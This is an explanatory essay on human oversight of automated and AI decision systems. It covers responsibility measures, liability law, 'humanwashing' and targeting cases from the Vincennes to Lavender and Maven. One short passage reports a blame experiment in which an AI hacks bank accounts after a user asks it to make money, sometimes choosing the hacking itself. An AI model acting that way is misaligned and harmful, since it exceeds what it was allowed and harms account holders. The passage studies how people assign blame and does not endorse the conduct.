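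Requiring a written value would not stop an official from entering a two-second review time for a decision that needs a minute. But others could challenge the number, and a trial with real operators could show whether two seconds was enough. The word "appropriate" alone gives a trial nothing to measure. Written values also create a risk that people will treat a completed form as proof of control. The 737 MAX's procedure for stopping MCAS would have satisfied such a form, but the crews couldn't rely on it.

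### Finding missing entries early in design

A missing entry is cheaper to find in a drawing than in a finished aircraft. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a way to look for missing entries. They start from a common description of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. The person and the machine each have their own cycle, often at very different speeds. The analyst draws the two cycles side by side and adds an arrow wherever one passes something to the other.

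The analyst then asks how each arrow could fail. The machine's output might be inaccurate, change too much after a small change in the input, or not show how uncertain it is. The person might use the output for something the designer never intended, or stop using it. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues analyze an imaginary AI system that helps air traffic controllers fit an unplanned landing into the queue. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to let it land sooner. The imaginary system recommends a new landing order, and the controller accepts it or makes a different plan. The researchers find three ways this recommendation step could fail. The recommendation might keep changing, the controller might not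 be able to understand it, or understanding it might take too long.

If the controller needs 20 seconds to check a landing order and the software replaces it every 12 seconds, the controller never finishes checking the current one. Some controllers would start to ignore the software, and others would accept orders they hadn't checked. The designer hasn't set a minimum review time. The software could hold each recommendation for at least 20 seconds, though it might then be out of date, or it could show only what has changed so that checking takes less time. The designer also hasn't set a default on silence, which would determine which landing order applies while the controller is still thinking.

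Other failures lead to other entries. If the recommendations become unstable when the software receives unusual data, the operating envelope is probably too wide, although Larwood and colleagues warn that an envelope is difficult to validate and its edge is difficult to detect. If controllers might accept every recommendation, the log has to record how often they accept them, and someone has to look for unusual patterns. Such a pattern would not prove that a controller had stopped checking, since controllers should accept good recommendations.

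Larwood and colleagues give no evidence that projects using their method have fewer accidents, and the method can't reveal a failure that no analyst thinks of. But it could have exposed at least one fatal gap in the design of Uber's test car. A diagram of the car's two cycles side by side would have shown no arrow leading to the response that the designers expected from the operator during the one-second pause.

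## What does a person who only approves contribute?

A log may show that an air traffic controller accepted 98% of the software's recommendations without showing what the controller contributed. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring that contribution as causal responsibility, calculated from how well the machine's output predicts what the person does. If the output predicts the person's action every time, the person's share of the responsibility is zero.

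### Turning approvals into a percentage

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit because nobody can predict the toss, while a coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of 0. For a person who either acts or doesn't, the entropy is

H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where *X* is the person's action and *p* is the share of cases in which they act. Someone who acts in 20% of cases has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. That is less than a coin toss, because "no action" would be a good guess.

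The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left about the person's action once the machine's classification, *Y*, is known. The person's causal responsibility is the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X).

In a hypothetical example, a machine examines 1,000 cases and flags 200 for action. One operator approves 196 of the flagged cases and acts on 4 of the other 800. Once we know whether the machine flagged a case, the remaining uncertainty about the operator's decision is 0.1414 bits for flagged cases and 0.0454 bits for the others. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.1414 + 0.8 × 0.0454, or about 0.065 bits. Without the machine's output, the uncertainty would be 0.722 bits, because the operator acts on 200 of the 1,000 cases. Knowing the machine's output therefore leaves about 9% of the uncertainty. The figure is much higher for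 a second operator who disagrees with the machine more often.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on flagged cases | 196 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Acts on other cases | 4 of 800 | 50 of 800 |
| Uncertainty about the action | 0.722 bits | 0.722 bits |
| Uncertainty left, given the machine's output | 0.065 bits | 0.432 bits |
| Causal responsibility | 9% | 60% |

These percentages are not rates of disagreement. The first operator departed from the machine's classification in 0.8% of cases and the second in 10%.

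### When the machine sees better than the person

Douer and Meyer predict a person's share before anyone uses a system by comparing how well the person and the machine can tell the two kinds of case apart. Suppose a sensor's readings are higher on average for missiles than for birds, but the two sets of readings overlap. Detection sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a sensitivity of 0, the sensor is useless. At 1, with the threshold halfway between the averages, it catches 69% of the missiles and wrongly flags 31% of the birds. At 2.3, it catches 87% and wrongly flags 13%.

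Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless and leaves the final decision to an operator. In their main example, 20% of the objects are targets. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. If the operator's sensitivity is more than triple the machine's, the operator's share is nearly 100%. When both are equally good, the share is roughly 40% to 60%. It is higher when both are equally poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

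The low shares depend on the machine and the operator weighing errors the same way. A machine designed never to miss a missile may flag so many birds that an operator who worries about wasting interceptors has to judge most flags independently. When their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, the operator's share can be 40% to 50% even if the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator.

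The model can also give the same share to a person in the loop and a person on the loop, because an ideal operator combines the same evidence and reaches the same decision in both cases. Only the button press differs. But real operators sometimes fail to respond, and then the default matters. Suppose an operator agrees with everything the machine proposes but sleeps through a tenth of its 200 flags. In the loop, 180 of the flagged actions go ahead, and the formula gives the operator a share of 14%, due entirely to the flags they missed. On the loop, all 200 go ahead, and the operator's share is 0%.

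Douer and Meyer's model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how often the machine errs. It also assumes that the operator and the machine each have some evidence of their own and that their abilities stay constant. The model doesn't account for time. A hurried person probably sees less than a rested person with time to look, so a share calculated for normal conditions may be too high for a fast decision. Saad and Meyer (2023) developed a different model for changing conditions in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*. They found that a person's share can be very sensitive to changes in their ability to detect a signal, for example through fatigue, and called this a "Responsibility Cliff".

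### Students who should have deferred

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students saw rectangles and had to reject the ones that probably came from a batch of longer, defective items. A red or green square showed a machine's verdict. Some students had an easy version of the task (sensitivity 2.3) and others had a hard one (sensitivity 1). Each student worked with a machine of each quality.

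| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model was mostly close, but it failed badly when students had a hard task and a good machine. They overrated their own judgement and overruled the machine too often. They performed about as well as a detector with a sensitivity of 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the machine. A second experiment with 30 students repeated this condition and got 43%.

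The second experiment also tested a machine that was just as sensitive but had a very different threshold. It caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the good items. As the model predicted, students relied on it much less. Their measured share was 85%, against a prediction of 73%. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, so the model ranks the conditions well, but it can still be off by 34 percentage points for one of them.

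Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so these experiments show little about decisions made in two or three seconds. They do show that people don't automatically switch to only approving when a machine is better than they are, and that some keep contributing and make the result worse.

### Two thousand litres of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

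An alert that a container is empty is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell without the alert whether a container was empty about 90% of the time, since they often remembered filling it. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator thinks the container is full despite an alert, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing full containers costs 5,040 shekels on average, so pressing the button anyway has an expected cost of about 11 shekels. Climbing up to look takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert is right. An operator who wants to minimise losses should therefore always press the button, and the formula then gives the operator a causal responsibility of zero.

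The researchers described a case to five people at the factory. In the case, an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The operator's shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The factory's own control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The factory's shift supervisor, quality manager and chief financial officer held the operator in the case fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them.

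Douer and colleagues conclude that managers may unfairly blame operators who were right to trust a machine. But the managers had a point, because the operator could have called the supervisor. A full container lasts about four hours, so the supervisor would have known at once that the alert was false, and the call would have taken much less than 15 minutes. The calculated value of zero depends on the assumption that the operator's only alternative was to climb the container. In the operator's defence, 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day, and nothing marked this one as unusual. A better design would have had the computer compare each alert with the time of the last filling.

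### What the measure misses

A person can score high without contributing anything useful. If the machine in the first example had been right in all 1,000 cases, the operator who scored 9% would have made 8 mistakes and the operator who scored 60% would have made 100. Someone who ignored the evidence and chose cases by lottery, acting on 40 of the 200 flagged cases and 160 of the other 800, would score 100%, because knowing the machine's output would not help anyone predict what this person did.

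A person can also score low despite working carefully. Suppose an operator examines every flag and would have rejected a bad one, but the machine makes no mistakes that month. The operator approves every flag and scores zero, as would a colleague who never looked. Over a longer period, the careful operator would score slightly higher. If the machine flags 200,000 of a million cases, 20 of the flags are wrong, and the operator rejects exactly those 20, the operator's share is 0.04%. If each rejection saved a life, that share would be a poor measure of what the operator did, because entropy depends on how often people depart from the machine's output and not on the stakes.

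An operator and a machine can also agree because both are good at the job. An operator who worked in another room and never saw the machine's output might still agree with it in 992 of 1,000 cases. The formula would again give 9%, because it measures the person's unique contribution, the part that the machine's output does not already account for. The machine's unique contribution would be small too, since the operator would have reached nearly all the same decisions without it.

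Finally, the measure covers only the operator's action at the moment of decision. It leaves out the engineer who set the threshold and the commander who chose where to switch the machine on. Even when the operator's share is zero, people may still have a great deal of influence over the system through these earlier choices.

Because of these problems, a very low share only gives a reason to ask whether the person adds anything. Finding out requires testing the person on cases where the machine is wrong.

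### Judging a single accident

The measure is an average, so it can't show who caused a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single events. The first compares the conclusion a rational person would draw from all the evidence with those they would draw from the machine's evidence alone and from their own alone. The closer the conclusion from all the evidence is to the one from the machine's evidence, the smaller the person's share of responsibility. The second rates how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew.

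In one example, a machine reports a threat, and its report alone would justify a 72% belief that the threat is real. The person's own observation strongly suggests otherwise and alone would justify only a 1% belief. Together they justify an 8% belief, so the person ignores the warning, and the threat turns out to be real. The person supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, but ignoring the warning was entirely reasonable.

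This treats the vigilant approver better, because someone whose own evidence fully agrees with the machine's gets a share of 50%. But the calculation assumes that people use all their evidence rationally, so it would also credit an operator for a camera image on the screen that they never looked at. The reasonableness rating also has a technical flaw, because it depends on the units in which an analyst counts gains and losses. In the example, obeying the warning gets a rating of almost zero, but it would get about 20% if the analyst divided every gain and loss by ten.

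Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose assigning responsibility for a harm by asking whether it would also have occurred if a human had decided alone. They consider systems in which an AI handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If the AI decided wrongly alone, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the rule for asking a person. If the AI passed the case on and the person made a mistake they would have made anyway, responsibility falls on the person. The scheme does not clearly cover ratification, where a person who would have been right alone approves the AI's wrong answer. Here the harm was avoidable, but the AI did not make the final decision.

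### Crumple zones and responsibility gaps

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can protect a technology's reputation in the way that a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control. One of her examples was the crash of Air France 447.

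The Tempe crash fits this description in part. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame because she had broken the rules by watching her phone. But Uber's choices had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous, so she may have received more than her share.

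The opposite worry is that nobody will be properly responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People who make or run a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for what they could neither predict nor control. Douer and Meyer use the same term for the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between people and machines. Their measure might help with that division, but it can't close Matthias's gap, because calculating that an operator contributed 9% doesn't identify anyone who should answer for the other 91%.

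The law can close part of the responsibility gap by making an owner or manufacturer pay for harm without proof of fault. This compensates victims but doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame. An organisation that can't tell who was responsible may also find it convenient to blame the operator.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, published in 2018, tries to prevent both. It sets two conditions:

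1. Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. An emergency brake that stops for a child and ignores a plastic bag is doing what its designers and users have reason to want.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise that they are answerable for its effects.

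Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. An emergency brake could meet both even if the driver contributed nothing, provided its engineers understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Douer and Meyer assume that a person is meaningfully involved only if they have some causal responsibility for the outcome. The two approaches therefore disagree about fast automatic systems, mainly because Douer and Meyer look at the operator while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look at everyone involved.

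Considering everyone involved makes the theory better suited to decisions that are too fast for an operator, but it also makes its conditions hard to check. The driver, the manufacturer and a pedestrian may have conflicting reasons, and someone has to decide which reasons the car should track. In a large company, each engineer may understand one component while nobody understands the whole system. A manager who signs for such a system could, like an operator, become a crumple zone and take the blame for failures they had little control over.

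### Who people hold responsible

Several experiments published in 2026 examined how people assign responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. After watching each problem develop, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI could block some as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. The right action was available in the first nine emergencies, but in the last one every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

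People who had only one available action felt less responsible than people in the other groups, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less. Whether people had two, four or six options made no detectable difference. The reported statistics imply that the number of options explains about 36% of the variation in how people ranked their own responsibility, which is a large effect, but only about 4% of the variation in their ratings of the AI.

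The people with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI had removed every wrong action. They could still reject the remaining action, but participants across all groups rejected what the AI offered in at most 50 of about 2,800 decisions. The design therefore made the drone safer but reduced its supervisors to approving the AI's choice, and they noticed. Leaving two options preserved the feeling of responsibility but did not detectably improve decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering meaningless choices. The participants were novices handling simulated emergencies, so professional supervisors might feel differently.

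Outsiders may still hold the person responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people stories in which a two-member bank team made a harmful lending mistake and it was unclear which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. One of the four studies suggested that this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose.

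In the experiment that compared viewpoints, people working with an AI gave themselves an average of 56 points for responsibility and another person in the same position 64. The operator and the managers at the cheese factory differed in a similar way. But the students who judged rectangles rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

People can also put most of the blame on an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. The table shows the average blame, out of 100, in an experiment with about 160 people.

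| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

In further experiments, people judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. They also saw the AI's developer as an important cause. Mentioning the developer reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the role they gave the AI.

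These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. People assume that the human had more freedom in stories that leave the cause unclear, and they blame the AI in stories where it chose the harmful method. An approver falls between these cases, because the machine proposes the method and the person permits it. Neither set of stories tested that arrangement or involved a fast decision. But the results suggest that who gets the blame could depend on whether an investigator describes an accident as a person's approval or a machine's choice.

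### Liability at level 2 and level 3

The law already has to divide responsibility between drivers and car manufacturers. In a level 2 car, the person behind the wheel is usually still the legal driver, however little they steer. The driver is responsible for traffic offences and careless supervision, while the manufacturer may have to pay if a defect in the car contributed to a crash.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The jury's percentages are judgements about fault, not measures of entropy. A driver who has a duty to watch the road can be mostly at fault for a crash even if Autopilot does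 nearly all the steering on the journey.

That duty changes at level 3. Since 2017, German law has let drivers turn away from the road while such a system is driving, provided they stay ready to take over when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that they should. A driver who meets these conditions has a good defence against a claim of carelessness. A crash victim can usually still claim from the owner's insurer, because German law makes owners liable even when they are not at fault, and the insurer may then pursue the manufacturer. The industry's shorthand that manufacturers take on liability at level 3 is therefore too simple.

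| | Level 2 | Level 3, while the system drives | Level 3, after the driver ignores a request for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's main duty | Watch the road and correct the car | Stay available | Take over |
| Who answers for the driving | The driver | Varies by country. Under the UK's planned scheme, the company behind the system | The driver |
| Who compensates victims | Usually an insurer, sometimes the manufacturer | Usually an insurer, which may pursue the manufacturer | Usually an insurer, with a stronger case that the driver was at fault |

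Level 3 rules match liability more closely to what a person can do. A driver who is allowed to read a book has no chance of noticing a cyclist and is not liable for failing to notice one. Level 2 rules rely on a duty that many people perform badly, as when the test-track drivers looked at an obstacle and still hit it. The level 2 rule is defensible because the driver chose to switch the system on and someone needs an incentive to watch. But an incentive only helps with failures that effort can prevent. If the manufacturer could foresee that attentive people would also fail, making it share the cost gives it a reason to improve the design.

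### The charge of humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse people who promote AI systems of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human does. This resembles "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate a product's environmental benefits. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, they say, the system is probably a case of humanwashing.

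They also object to the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, information flows from the sensors to a controller, and commands flow back to the motors. A system that recommends whether to grant a loan has no such return path. This objection applies less to driving and flying, where a person who steers is part of a control loop. Even there, "human in the loop" can mean that the person steers, approves or merely watches.

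The law can encourage token involvement, since an organisation may be able to avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions by adding a person. Wilson and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies escape accountability for them. Their position paper has no new data, so it does not show how common the practice is. The term "washing" suggests an intent to mislead, but some companies may sincerely believe that their reviewers catch errors.

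It is fair to ask for evidence that the person contributes, but the contribution of a vigilant person who supervises an excellent machine may not show up for months. Such a person also scores close to zero on Douer and Meyer's measure. A fairer test is to plant errors and count how many the person stops. Someone who catches all of 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10% of similar errors, while someone who approves all 30 is only ratifying the machine's decisions. The result would not settle whether the check is worth having, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. But a company that advertises human oversight of a fast, dangerous system and has never run such a test has no good answer to the charge that its overseer only ratifies.

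## What has AI-assisted targeting done to human approval?

Militaries that use AI to find targets usually promise that a person approves each strike. The value of that approval depends partly on why the person has so little time. A ship's crew has only seconds or minutes to respond to an incoming missile, and its commanders can't extend that. But when a headquarters works through a list of buildings to bomb, the time available depends mostly on how many strikes its commanders want that day. They could allow more time by striking fewer targets or employing more reviewers.

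Some decisions fall between the two kinds of haste, such as a strike on an enemy commander who is about to drive away. But the two kinds need different remedies, and the best-documented failures, which predate modern AI, involve the first kind.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, speed and height. It recorded flight 655 climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners send, although military aircraft can send one too. Kahn and colleagues overstated what Aegis could do when they wrote that the ship's system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis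 as able to identify a type of aircraft.

The timeline comes from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Times are approximate, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Minutes before firing | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | An aircraft 47 miles away, with a civilian-type code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
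| 4 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 3 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer tells the captain it may be an airliner |
| 2 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 1 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | A crew member begins to report that the aircraft is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
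| 0 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. But the device that read transponder codes did not follow the selected aircraft. It stayed set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The ship's main computer never linked the military code to the airliner.

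Investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. A crew member may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others heard it as the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced they are under attack unconsciously misread the data to fit that belief. The correct altitude was available on individual consoles but not on the large screens that the senior officers watched. The captain's adviser on air threats had it in front of him but passed on the spoken reports without looking.

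The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots. He gained roughly a minute and a half by holding fire at 20 miles, but the information he received in that time was worse. The aircraft also didn't respond to repeated radio warnings, which made it look hostile. Investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

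Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought one fact would probably not have settled the matter with so little time left. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. All three were judging their own forces. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had decided the same aircraft was no threat, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

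A second approval did not help. Rogers asked the task force commander for permission, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no live link to the ship's data, so he could not check the claim that the aircraft was an F-14. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving.

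### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who had misread largely correct data fifteen years earlier, the battery's operators correctly read a display that was wrong.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's transponder did not reply. The soldiers believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

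The soldiers operating the Patriot battery could not tell why their display was wrong. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land happened to meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for another transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

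The British board of inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew followed the rules for self-defence, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile. The board blamed the rules and the training, among other factors.

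On 2 April, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. Military investigators found that two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how they had done so or why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation if both use the same software, because a software fault can cause the same error in both.

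The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance against enemy missiles a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000, the software would have mistaken about four aircraft for missiles, compared with the nine real missiles. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

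More control would not have been enough for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They also needed a working link to other radars so they could check their display. On the *Vincennes*, a glance at a console would have shown that the report of the aircraft descending was false.

Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy Super Hornet for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

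### From sensor data to an approved target

A planned strike passes through more hands. The stages vary between militaries, but a simplified version looks like this.

| Stage | What people decide | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether an image, signal or other record shows something of military interest | Picking out vehicles, buildings or patterns of behaviour |
| Nomination | Whether there is enough evidence to propose it as a target | Combining sources and summarising the case |
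| Ranking | Which targets to consider first | Scoring them by importance or urgency |
| Review | Whether a strike would be lawful and wise, and how many civilians it might harm | Estimating damage and finding similar cases |
| Approval | Whether to strike, wait or ask for more information | Presenting the options |

British doctrine divides the review between two advisers, according to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks. The legal adviser considers whether a strike on the target would be lawful, and the policy adviser considers whether the military should carry it out. For example, killing a senior enemy commander might be lawful but wreck secret ceasefire talks he is taking part in, and there is no formula for how much those talks are worth.

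The commander approves the strike last and sees only what earlier stages have let through. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap" because the software has already shaped the choice. Later reviewers can also mistake an early error for a fact. If an analyst or a program labels a school as a barracks, the ranking will treat it as a barracks, the damage estimate will count soldiers in it, and the lawyer will consider whether it is lawful to bomb soldiers. Each reviewer could work carefully and still approve the strike.

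### How much time does each target get?

War on the Rocks gives a widely cited figure of 1,000 US strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one about every 86 seconds. It treats that interval as the time available for each targeting decision, but the two would be equal only if one person reviewed every target, one after another, for the full 24 hours.

With several reviewers, the average time each of them can give a target is

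t = (R × h) / (N × k),

where *R* is the number of reviewers, *h* is the hours each of them works, *N* is the number of targets and *k* is the number of people who must review each target. The staffing levels below are invented.

| Targets in a day | Reviewers | Hours each | Reviews per target | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 7.2 minutes |
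| 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 3.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 2 | 36 minutes |

For a planned strike, review time is therefore largely a staffing decision. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets twice, for half an hour each time, would take 1,000 hours, or 84 people each working one 12-hour shift. A large military could find 84 people, though training them to judge intelligence and law would take longer. If software then doubled the number of targets and the staff stayed the same, the time available to review each target would halve, even if nobody had decided to weaken the review.

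Several strikes may also hit one target. Staff can review fixed targets months before a war, so that the review on the day only has to confirm that nothing has changed. A quick approval is therefore easier to defend for a runway, whose use rarely changes, than for a building that may have new occupants.

### Lavender and the reported 20-second reviews

The best-known claim about short reviews comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and officers chose the score above which someone became a possible target.

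One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at that stage and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The report also said that the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If so, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 errors, and checking the person's sex would miss every man wrongly marked.

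The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides accept that a tool of this name existed but disagree about what it did and whether the independent examination took place. Outsiders have no records that would settle this. The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's account of his own work, so it can't establish an average for the whole military. But several officers described a similar reliance on the system, which makes his account harder to dismiss as one person's carelessness.

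If the account is accurate, the number of targets does not explain such short reviews. Fifty 20-second checks take about 17 minutes, so an officer with dozens of targets a day could have spent much longer on each, unless other duties filled the shift. Even at half an hour per name, 50 people could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about a month, though the commanders would have had to accept a slower start to the bombing.

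### Maven, the Iran war and the Minab school

The US military used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to the CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Several sources familiar with the operations told CNN that tools including Anthropic's Claude had sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. War on the Rocks describes Claude as running within the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helped generate and rank targets.

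In a video Palantir released in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. People previously did this in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. Maven therefore works at several stages before approval. The demonstration showed that the process was faster, but not how often the nominated targets were wrong.

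Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. CNN's account does not contradict him, but his statement does not cover how long the person making the final choice spends reviewing it or what they can check. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process a military can use AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no minimum review time.

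The war's most disputed strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab in February. Iranian state media said it killed at least 168 children, while Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* puts the toll at 155 children and staff.

CNN reports as fact that the strike was American, but mentions AI's possible role only as a question that congressional Democrats had put to the Pentagon. The military used AI widely in the war, so a connection is possible, but this does not show that AI nominated or misidentified this building.

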